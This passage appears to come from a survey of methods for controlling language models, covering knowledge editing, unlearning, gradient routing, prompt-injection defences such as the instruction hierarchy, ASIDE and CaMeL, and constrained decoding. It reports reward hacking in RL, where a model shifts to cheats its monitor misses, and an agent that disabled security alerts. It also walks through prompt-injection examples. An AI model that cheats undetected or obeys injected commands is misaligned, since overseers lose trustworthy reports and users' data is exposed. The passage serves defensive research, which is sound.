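A fact may also depend on different weights for different kinds of question. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts through the training of two OLMo models. They asked about each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. In about half of the cases, a fact that the model could use in one format did not become available in every other format it had already mastered, as would be expected if the model had one store of facts.

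Elhelo and colleagues then searched finished models for the set of neurons and attention heads behind each combination of fact and format. In one model, removing the set for a country's official language in one format lowered accuracy on that combination by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. The search favored sets that were separate from each other, so it shows that such sets exist but doesn't establish that all of a model's knowledge divides this neatly. Even so, an operator who edits the medicine's limit and checks it with an open question might get the old limit in a multiple-choice quiz. Letting the model reason in writing before it answered also recovered much of the lost accuracy, apparently because the reasoning used the sets for other formats.

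### Implied facts and accumulated damage

A new daily limit changes other facts too. If each tablet contains 500 milligrams, the most a person may take falls from eight tablets to six. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested 5,000 edits for such consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). The editing methods often failed to produce them, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. This is probably because a fact in the prompt is available to every later step of the answer, while an edit is tied to the key that one phrasing produces.

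Even the direct effect of an edit was weaker than early scores suggested. Many tests had fed the model the correct answer one token at a time and checked whether it predicted the next token. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues made models write the whole answer themselves, and success fell from about 96% to 38.5%. The methods failed badly over a run of 1,000 successive edits.

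Overlapping keys may explain the damage. Suppose each edit disturbs an unrelated fact by 1% of the edit's size, in a random direction. After 10,000 edits, the disturbances add up to about $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 = 1$, as large as a deliberate edit. Akshat Gupta and colleagues found in 2024 that models edited with ROME and MEMIT forgot other facts gradually at first, then suddenly lost most of their ability. AlphaEdit, a later method, restricts each change to directions that a large sample of ordinary keys barely uses. This makes long runs of edits much safer, but it protects a fact only to the extent that the sample represents it.

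### Knowledge that comes back

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model instead of replacing it, usually by training the model to do badly on a chosen subject. A little further training on that subject usually restores much of what seemed lost. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a recent method that trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the text it should forget. The model did badly on that text at first, but fine-tuning reversed most of the effect.

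One likely reason is that unlearning blocks the usual way of retrieving the knowledge but leaves the weights that hold it mostly unchanged. Nobody can check this directly in an ordinary model, because nobody knows which weights hold the knowledge. *LACUNA* (2026) provides test models in which those weights are known. The models are trained on the names, phone numbers and email addresses of invented people. These people are divided into six groups, three to be forgotten and three to be kept, and each group's details can change only its own set of weights during training. A researcher can then run an unlearning method and compare the weights it altered with the weights that hold the details.

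### Deciding where a network learns

LACUNA depends on knowing in advance where the model will put something, and the same idea can serve as a remedy. Seet and colleagues argue that attempts to tie a concept to one part of an ordinary network will typically fail, because features overlap, and that designers have to deal with this in the architecture. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, deals with it in the training procedure. In its simplest form it adds one factor to the ordinary weight update:

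$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\, m_i(x)\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i}.$$

The engineer chooses the mask $m_i(x)$ for each kind of training example $x$, setting it to 1 if the example should update weight $i$ and 0 if it should not. Suppose a passage about dosing would normally change two weights by 0.3 and 0.1. If the mask is 0 for the first weight and 1 for the second, only the second changes. The model still uses both weights to predict the passage, because the mask applies only when the software computes the update.

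Cloud and colleagues showed that this can produce something close to a control for a single topic. They trained a model with 303 million weights and routed what it learned from the token "California" into the first number of the residual stream, across most of the model's layers. Adding to that number then made the model write about California. In an ordinary model, the same number would probably have no meaning of its own.

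The number also came to represent words that the researchers had not routed to it. The tokens most closely aligned with it included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once a region contains features that help to predict "California", the model uses them on related text as well, so it is less likely to learn the same features elsewhere. Absorption is useful for removing a whole subject when only part of it has been labelled, but it is a problem for someone who wants to control California without affecting Oregon.

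To remove a subject, the researchers add spare neurons, route the subject's text to them, and delete them after training. They used this to remove the subject of forests and trees from a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories. When they had labelled only some of the stories on that subject, this worked better than filtering the labelled ones out of the training data. But the model also got worse at the other stories.

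The side effects were larger in an attempt to remove knowledge of virology from a model with 700 million weights. Deleting the region at first raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). A short repair on ordinary text corrected most of the harm to ordinary text. Even after a little retraining on virology, the loss on virology text was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text.

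### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The damage to ordinary text arises because the rest of the network has learned to work with the region that someone later deletes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this problem with a variant called selective gradient masking. The work came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. It sorts the training text into three groups:

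| Text | While predicting | While updating |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | Whole network takes part | Only the removable part learns |
| Labelled as something else | Removable part switched off | Only the rest learns |
| Unlabelled | Whole network takes part | Everything learns |

The middle row gives the network practice at working without the removable part.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. They compared the result with two kinds of filtering. The weak filter left out articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology, and the strict filter also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

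Selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did, plausibly because an article about a chemist or a national park can teach some biology without being labelled as biology. The model kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than under strict filtering, but less than under weak filtering. Its general knowledge fell by about as much as if it had lost 5% or 6% of the training computation. Both filtered models ended up better at general subjects, because the training time saved on biology went to other material. But masking removed more biology than filtering did for any given level of general knowledge.

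The removal was also much harder to reverse than with ordinary unlearning. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on biology until it matched a model that had never had biology removed. After selective gradient masking, this took about seven times as much text as after a standard unlearning method, and about as much as after strict filtering. All of these models can still relearn biology, just as a model never trained on it can learn it.

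### Tolerating wrong labels

The case for routing over filtering depends largely on how each handles bad labels, which Shilov and colleagues tested in a smaller experiment. They trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, then removed Spanish from the model. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. The model's remaining Spanish ability roughly matched what an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 divided by 144 million, or about 0.7%. With filtering it would be 100%, because a model trained on filtered data learns normally from everything the filter misses.

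Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. The likely mechanism is absorption. In a test of the trained model without any masks, Spanish text would have changed the Spanish part much more than English text would.

Roland and colleagues applied the approach to models with up to 5 billion weights. Their method adds a small removable module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Because an operator can switch each subject's modules on or off separately, one training run produces 16 versions of the model. A hospital and a public website could use the same weights with different modules switched on.

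A score of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. When half the data had no labels, the average score on removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. A score of 0.60 does not necessarily mean that much knowledge of the subject remains, because most of the words in a scientific paper are ordinary English, and a model that had never seen the subject could predict many of them.

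With complete labels, filtering worked about as well as the modules. So did the simpler method of training an ordinary model without the four subjects and then adding a small LoRA correction for each. The modules did better when the researchers switched on several at once. Roland and colleagues haven't tested how instruction training or RLHF affects the separation. That is a large gap, because every commercial chatbot goes through similar training, and neither procedure is designed to keep the modules separate.

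### Networks with very few connections

Routing requires someone to choose the subject and label the text. OpenAI researchers instead let training determine where everything goes, but gave the model so few connections that people can find things afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

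For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues then removed as much of the network as they could while leaving it able to do the task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, single or double. Another early neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the current position. A positive value there makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single mark more likely. The complete circuit has nine connections.

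The circuit is almost simple enough to edit by hand, since reversing the sign of one signal should make the model close text with the wrong mark. But the circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine of them. Some components also respond to other things in ordinary code, so an engineer would still have to check any edit for side effects.

A second circuit shows how understanding a model can help with robustness. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit alone that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

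*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can make sense of a substantial fraction of a weight-sparse model's nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect such models to match leading systems.

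They therefore tried using a sparse model as a guide to an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with "bridges" at each layer that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the wrong mark. A similar experiment with a different signal had a weaker effect. These are preliminary results on two very easy tasks in a four-layer model, but they suggest a way to change specific signals in a network that wasn't built to allow it.

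### Keeping facts outside the network

Another option is to leave facts out of the weights altogether. Many chatbots already search a collection of documents and put what they find in the prompt. Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues built the lookup into the prediction itself in *Generalization through Memorization* (2020). Their model keeps a store of passages it has seen, finds those most similar to the current text, and combines the words that came next in them with its own prediction:

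$$p(y) = \lambda\, p_{\text{store}}(y) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}(y).$$

Deleting an entry from the store is an ordinary database operation that is exact, takes effect immediately, and doesn't harm other entries. But it removes only the first term of the sum. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.25, and the store gives the old limit for a medicine a probability of 0.9 while the network gives it 0.2. The combined probability is 0.375. After the deletion, if nothing else in the store supports the old limit, the probability is still 0.15, because the network learned the figure too.

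Complete deletion therefore requires a network that never learned the fact. Sewon Min and colleagues did this for copyrighted text in their SILO models (2023). They trained the network only on text in the public domain or under permissive licences, and kept the rest in a store from which publishers could withdraw their work. With access to the store, the network closed 90% of the gap in performance with a model trained on everything. Linxi Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to individual facts in their limited memory language models. During training, the model learns to write a database query where a fact belongs, and the loss excludes the answer that comes back, so the model is rewarded for looking the fact up but not for memorising it.

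This is the most convincing answer to the operator's problem with the new daily limit. The chatbot reads the current figure each time and can work out the number of tablets from it. The models in Cohen's tests also did best when the new fact was in the prompt. In practice, though, the search may return an out-of-date leaflet, or the network may have learned the old figure from a sentence that nobody recognised as stating it.

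### From knowledge to behaviour

In late 2026, the things people most want to control are rarely single facts. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because of how it behaved. It isn't obvious that a behaviour can be given one place in a network, as knowledge of biology can.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that some facts or skills can be given one place and removed. The researchers gave models two sets of extra neurons during reinforcement learning, one of which was removable. When a monitor caught the model cheating, only the removable set learned from that attempt. Both sets learned from all other attempts. The researchers also trained the model on a related task with the removable set switched off, and deleted that set at the end.

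In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles on which it could cheat in several ways, only one of which the monitor could detect. With an ordinary penalty for detected cheating, the model stopped cheating that way but used another on about 26% of attempts. Someone relying on the monitor would have thought it was honest. With routing, the model cheated openly on up to 38% of attempts during training, but almost never after the deletion. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, its success rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

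Unlike a penalty, including the probe penalties that Fel and colleagues used, the monitor never changes the reward, so training does not tend to favour cheats that the monitor misses. In this experiment the recognised cheat also earned full reward, so a new kind of cheat could have earned little more.

In a larger experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-32B on recordings of other models' programming work, half of which contained cheating. When told to cheat, the model trained with routing never did, while a model trained only on honest recordings cheated about 30% of the time. This result comes from one training run and 99 tasks, and most methods did about equally well when the models weren't told to cheat. Ward and colleagues also point out that a model that won't cheat when told to is disobeying its user, which isn't always desirable.

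They also describe failures. If the full model cheats on every attempt, it never practises the real task. Useful skills can end up in the part that someone later deletes. Deleting that part also doesn't remove kinds of cheating that differ too much from those the monitor caught.

This last condition is the main reason to doubt that honesty can have one place. A true answer about ibuprofen and a false one draw on the same knowledge of ibuprofen. The false one is dishonest because it conflicts with what the model represents as true, and that can happen in any subject. To label examples for routing, someone would need to know whether each answer conflicts in this way. Staying within scope has the same difficulty, because it depends on what a particular user has authorised. The same commands to delete old files can be exactly what one task requires and a serious violation in another.

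Deletion also can't give a model a new ability. It might remove a habit of overstepping that training had added, much as it removed cheating on puzzles, but the model would still need to learn and keep the ability to notice that a task has reached its limit and stop. Cloud and colleagues make the related point that their own method works for behaviour only if what remains after the deletion still behaves coherently.

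A few features accounted for much of the emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, which is evidence that some broad tendencies aren't spread throughout a network. But so far, demonstrations of giving knowledge or behaviour one place have involved either subjects that a classifier can recognise or cheating on tasks where someone could label clear examples. Honesty in general is neither a recognisable subject nor a behaviour with clear examples to label.

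The health website's ban on personal doses raises similar problems. A module for medicines would be fairly easy to train and delete, but without it the chatbot would be worse at explaining the package it is allowed to quote. Shilov and colleagues also expect that people can restore a model's missing knowledge by putting it in the prompt. If a parent pasted in the leaflet and the child's weight, the chatbot would only need to multiply to work out the dose.

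## Can commands be kept apart from the text a model reads?

A parent who pastes a leaflet into the health website's chat expects the chatbot to use the facts in it, but documents can also contain commands. Suppose the chatbot searches for a syrup and finds a web page with a hidden instruction for AI assistants to recommend one brand. Neither the operator nor the parent wrote that instruction, but the model may obey it. This weakness, known as prompt injection, is more serious when a model can take actions. An email assistant might forward private messages because a stranger's email contained an instruction to do so.

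### One stream of tokens

Chat software puts the operator's rules in a system message, the user's question in a user message, and any web page it retrieves in a search tool's output. It then joins them into one sequence, with special marker tokens between them. The markers help, but the model has to learn from examples what they imply. An ordinary transformer gives the word "stop" the same embedding whether it appears in the operator's rules or on a stranger's web page. Its attention heads can draw on both, and no component checks who wrote a token before it influences the answer.

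Databases had a similar weakness, called SQL injection after the language of database commands. If a pharmacy's program inserts whatever a customer types in a search box into a command, the customer can change what the database does by typing part of a command instead of a medicine's name. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends a command with a blank in it and the customer's text separately. The database compares that text with the names of medicines and never runs it as a command.

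Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection can mislead developers, argues David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database handles commands and data differently, he says, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. He thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection and should limit the harm a model can do when it follows injected commands. This is a fair description of ordinary models, but it doesn't rule out a different architecture or safeguards outside the model.

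### Training a model to rank its instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool outputs. The model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with higher-ranked ones. For example, if the operator sets up a chatbot to sell cars and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, the model should sell cars in Spanish. The researchers trained the model to respond to conflicting instructions as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it couldn't continue.

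OpenAI later added a developer message between the system and user levels. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the resulting rule with sets. Let $\mathcal{B}_0$ contain every possible answer, and let $\mathcal{C}_i$ contain the answers allowed by the $i$-th role, counting from the top. Then

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if this leaves any answers,} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

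Suppose the health website's system message forbids personal doses. If a parent asks for an answer in Welsh, the model should comply, because it can do so with many permitted answers. It should ignore a request for a child's dose, because no permitted answer satisfies it. If the parent asks for both, no permitted answer satisfies the whole message, so under a literal reading of the formula the model should ignore the request for Welsh too. A sensible assistant would decline in Welsh, so even this exact definition requires judgement about what counts as one instruction.

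Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, to follow simple rules such as keeping a PIN secret. A second model wrote the lower-ranked messages, testing and revising its attacks against the current version of GPT-5-Mini. A short Python program checked whether each answer obeyed the higher-ranked rule. Some tasks penalised needless refusals, so GPT-5-Mini couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

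Average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Scores in science and mathematics hardly changed, but the model's win rate in chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

This is a considerable improvement, and it extended to kinds of attack that weren't in the training, but about 12% of the adaptive attacks still worked. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". If a defence stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. As with other trained behaviour, training makes a model less likely to obey commands planted in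 the text it reads, but doesn't rule it out.

Some models don't follow the ranking. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts over formatting, wording and style, where software can check compliance. Some models favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and for others it made no difference which message contained an instruction. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, although its residual stream contained a linear signal of which side would win. Steering raised its compliance with the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%, but directions chosen mainly for how well they separated the two outcomes gave much less control. The steering experiment covered only four conflicts in this model.

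A test of the hierarchy also has to account for tasks that a model would fail even without a conflicting instruction. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) therefore runs each task with and without the conflicting instruction. Its 78,894 test cases use six languages and vary the language of each instruction separately. An operator who writes rules in English needs this kind of test because users may write in another language, such as Welsh.

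### A test with crows

A harmless request is enough to test whether a model treats data as commands. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the model must say whether a passage about a failed product is positive or negative. The passage ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If the answer contains "murder", the model has followed a request that it should only have analysed.

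The researchers also put the request in the instructions, where the model should follow it. Let $y_i^I$ be the answer in that case, $y_i^D$ the answer when the request is in the data, and $w_i$ the telltale word. The separation score is

$$\text{sep} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } w_i \text{ in } y_i^I \text{ but not in } y_i^D}{\text{number of cases with } w_i \text{ in } y_i^I}.$$

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 requests and gives the telltale word for 600 of them when they are in the instructions. For 150 of those 600, it also gives the word when the request is in the data. It keeps the two apart in the other 450, so its separation score is 450/600, or 75%. Its utility is the share of all requests it follows when they are in the instructions, here 60%.

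None of the models that Zverev and colleagues tested achieved high separation. Better prompts and fine-tuning either failed to help much or reduced utility.

### Rotating the data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed the architecture so that the network receives each token's role directly. The surrounding software labels every token as instruction or data, according to where it came from. Instruction tokens keep their ordinary embeddings. For data tokens, ASIDE divides the embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

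$$(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, \ldots) \rightarrow (-x_2, x_1, -x_4, x_3, \ldots).$$

When a token with the embedding (3, 4) appears in data, its embedding is rotated to (−4, 3). The length stays the same, and the new embedding is at right angles to the old one because 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0. The rotation adds no weights, and it preserves the relations among data tokens because similar embeddings stay similar when rotated the same way.

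This rotation applies only to the data, so the network receives different numbers for the two roles, whereas rotating the whole residual stream and its matrices changes nothing. The network then needs fine-tuning to learn what the difference means. Zverev and colleagues used about 51,800 ordinary examples of instructions and inputs, none of them attacks. An email's sender can't undo the rotation by imitating a marker, because the email program assigns the label.

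The researchers compared ASIDE with ordinary versions of six models of 7 to 13 billion weights. The ordinary versions also had marker tokens and a prompt explaining which part was data. ASIDE raised the separation score in every model, from a gain of 12.3 percentage points in Llama 2 7B to 44.1 points in Mistral 7B. It also made the models less likely to obey commands hidden in data. The figures below are average attack success rates across the six models, so lower is better.

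| Test | Ordinary model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, commands in text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, commands in code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, command after the data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, command before and after the data | 45% | 36% |

Mistral had the largest gain in separation, but this gain is the least convincing because the model's utility fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Its separation score therefore depends on only about a quarter of the test cases, and could have risen because the model became less likely to answer the extra question in general. Zverev and colleagues attribute the drop to an unreliable utility measure, and Mistral did slightly better on another test of usefulness. Qwen3 8B is a better example because its separation rose from 45.3% to 71.4% and its utility also improved. But Llama 2 7B gained almost nothing on the third test in the table and did slightly worse on the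 fourth.

There is good evidence that the rotation itself caused the improvement. In the ASIDE model, probes could tell instructions from data perfectly at the first layer and remained more accurate than in the ordinary model, where they became reliable only after several layers. An earlier method, ISE, which adds a learned vector to each data embedding, also began with perfect separation but lost its advantage in later layers. When the researchers gave the hidden commands ordinary instruction embeddings inside an ASIDE model, the model followed them nearly twice as often.

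ASIDE makes the label exact, but the model's response to the label is still learned, so a model can follow a sentence even when it is correctly labeled as data. In a test where users tried to extract a secret password, attacks succeeded about 47% of the time against ASIDE models, compared with 56% for ordinary models. All of these tests used a single exchange. In a longer conversation, a user might ask the model to follow the steps in an attached file, and the software would have to determine whether those steps were still data.

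### Sending Bob a document

In 2023, Willison proposed using two models for an assistant that can use tools. One plans the work and never sees untrusted text, while the other reads that text but can't use tools. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich developed this into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

In their main example, which Willison explains, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planning model sees only the user's request, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python, something like this:

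```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
address = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
title = ask_reader("the document Bob wants", notes)
document = fetch(title)
send_email(address, document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. In the second and third lines, the reading model extracts the address and the title from the notes. A command hidden in the notes may make this model give a wrong answer, but that answer can only become the value of `address` or `title` and can't add a line to the program.

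A false address would still send the document to a thief, a problem Debenedetti and colleagues identified in Willison's original design. CaMeL therefore attaches a record to every value, stating where it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from other values keeps their history. Before each action, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks these records and allows or denies the action.

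Suppose the email policy requires the recipient to be on the attachment's list of permitted readers, and this document's list contains only the user and Bob. The interpreter sends the email if the notes contain Bob's real address. If someone has replaced that address with a stranger's, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it. The check doesn't use a language model, so no wording in the notes can change the rule.

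*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that use tools. That figure comes from the first version of the CaMeL paper. A revised version gave 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The defended agent therefore completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks, which seems acceptable where a mistake could expose private files.

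### Right action, wrong content

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains that keeping the planner away from untrusted text guarantees which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions, but not that the data passed to those actions are right. CaMeL's policies also protect the data, but only against mistakes that someone has written a policy to catch.

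For example, someone might change the notes to name last year's price list instead of this year's. If Bob may read both, every check passes and he receives the wrong file. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, also point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect the final text it shows the user. A misleading sentence in a report can reappear in the summary, and the user may act on it. Information can also leak indirectly. If a program fetches a web page once for each unpaid bill, the page's owner can count the bills.

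Somebody also has to write and update the policies, which is a lot of work for a company with hundreds of tools. Strict policies interrupt users more often, and people who see many approval requests start to approve them without reading. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge both burdens. Willison hopes good default policies and a clear interface will reduce them, but he is uneasy about any design that relies on ordinary users to think about security.

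CaMeL also depends on the user's request being trustworthy and the planning model interpreting it correctly. The OpenAI agent that disabled security alerts had misread a genuine instruction from its user, so separating commands from data would not have stopped it. A policy requiring approval to disable alerts might have stopped it.

### Longer plans and fewer powers

CaMeL normally detects that an action breaks a policy only when the program reaches that action. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of an agent that investigates a security alert and then disconnects a computer from the network, an action that requires approval. If the plan contains no approval step, the agent may complete a long investigation before CaMeL stops it. CaMeLoT checks the possible paths through the program before anything runs, and sends a description of any failure to the planning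 model so it can repair the plan. The check handles loops conservatively, so it may reject some safe plans.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Planning is much harder here because the planner can't see the screen and has to plan for every possible pop-up and login page. The planner's programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

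Policies are also harder to write for clicks. Sending an email has a clear meaning, but a click on the screen might log the user in, delete a file or open an advertisement. Foerster and colleagues ran their system without policies and showed that a page could mislead the reading model into choosing a harmful branch of the plan. Cross-checks between models and against the page's code can make this less likely, but the researchers found attacks that defeated each kind.

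Other designs give the agent less freedom from the start. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes designs by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that deliberately prevent an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks. David C similarly recommends that a model processing someone's text have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email then couldn't send private files, however the email was worded. But the rule would also stop it from sending Bob his document if strangers could edit the meeting notes.

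For the health website, these methods can help protect the operator's rules from commands in a leaflet or on a web page. They do much less to stop the model from giving a dose, because a parent who asks for one is a genuine user and the leaflet may contain only facts. CaMeL could follow every permission while its reading model multiplied the child's weight by the number of milligrams per kilogram to get a dose. To prevent that, the operator would need a rule about the content of the answer and a way to check the answer before the parent sees it.

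## How much can be written as exact rules and enforced or proved?

A short program can decide whether an answer contains a digit. Writing one that decides whether an answer contains a dose for a particular child is much harder, because that depends on what the words mean and what the parent asked. Software can therefore completely enforce a rule about digits, but a rule about doses needs judgement from a person or another model. Most rules that people want AI systems to follow fall between these two.

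### Removing forbidden tokens

Softmax gives every token some chance of coming next, but the software that picks the token can refuse to consider some of them. This is called constrained decoding. The rule is usually a formal grammar, an exact definition of which strings are allowed. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes how an ordinary program, called an incremental parser, reads the text so far and returns the set $A$ of tokens that the grammar allows next. The software removes the others and rescales the rest:

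$$q(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{s \in A} p(s)} \text{ for } t \text{ in } A, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose a parent asks the health website how much syrup to give, and the grammar forbids digits. If the model has four candidates for the first token, the step looks like this:

| Token | Model's probability | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| "5" | 60% | 0% |
| "Ask" | 20% | 50% |
| "Check" | 15% | 37.5% |
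| "Call" | 5% | 12.5% |

The probability of a digit is now exactly zero, in any language and after any prompt. Neither training nor steering can achieve this. But the chatbot can still write "five millilitres" in words, and it can no longer give the poison centre's phone number.

A stricter grammar could accept only sentences copied from approved packages, which would stop the chatbot from writing out a dose it had calculated. The chatbot could still quote the wrong package, because a grammar can check the form of an answer but not whether it is true or suits the person asking.

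Masking also changes the relative probabilities of the allowed answers. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits, all equally likely under the model. The grammar allows only zeros after an initial 0, so it accepts 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Each should therefore have a probability of 1/17. But both digits are allowed in the first position, so the masked model starts with 0 half the time. It must then continue with zeros, which gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

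The mask checks only whether a beginning can lead to a valid ending, not how likely that ending is. The correct weight for each first token is its probability times the chance that the model would then finish the string validly without the mask. This is 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 for 0, and 1/2 for 1. The weights add up to 17/32, so the correct probability of starting with 0 is 1/17. *GrammarRL* (2026) notes that calculating these weights exactly is generally impractical for a language model, because it requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations.

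This could matter on the health website. Suppose the model writes "Give" as the start of a small dose for a toddler, but the only approved sentence that starts with "Give" is the one for adults. The mask then forces the chatbot to write the adult dose, even if the model assigned it a very low probability. *GrammarRL* trains the model with the mask in place and rewards complete answers, which should teach it to avoid such beginnings.

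Speed is no longer a major obstacle. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports a method that runs almost as fast as unconstrained generation, after some preparation for each grammar. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reduces that preparation for applications whose grammar changes often. But the software needs the model's probabilities at every step, so a customer who rents a model can use a grammar only if the provider supplies those probabilities or applies the mask itself.

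### Proving a property of a network

Masking enforces a rule while a model runs. Formal verification tries to prove beforehand that a network follows a rule for every input in some region:

$$\text{for all } x \text{ in } X, \quad f(x) \text{ is in } Y.$$

Suppose a small network controls a drug pump. Its input $x$ is how far a patient's reading is from normal, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and its output $y$ is how many units of the drug to give in the next hour. The rule is that $y$ must never exceed 1. There are infinitely many possible readings, so testing them one by one can't prove that the network always follows the rule.

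Let the network have two neurons, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$, and let $y$ be their sum. Bound propagation computes the range of each neuron and uses those ranges to bound $y$. When $x$ is between −1 and 1, each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the rule, because it allows both neurons to reach 1 at once. The first neuron reaches 1 only when $x$ is 1, and the second only when $x$ is −1.

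One remedy is to split the region. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, the second neuron is 0, so $y$ is at most 1. The same holds with the neurons swapped if $x$ is between −1 and 0, which proves the rule for every reading. Another remedy is to track how each bound depends on the input. On this region, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ never exceeds $(1+x)/2$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ never exceeds $(1-x)/2$. These two bounds add up to 1, so the rule follows without splitting.

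Leading tools combine both remedies. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner was α,β-CROWN, which propagates straight-line bounds on graphics processors and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose.

### Why exact checking can take so long

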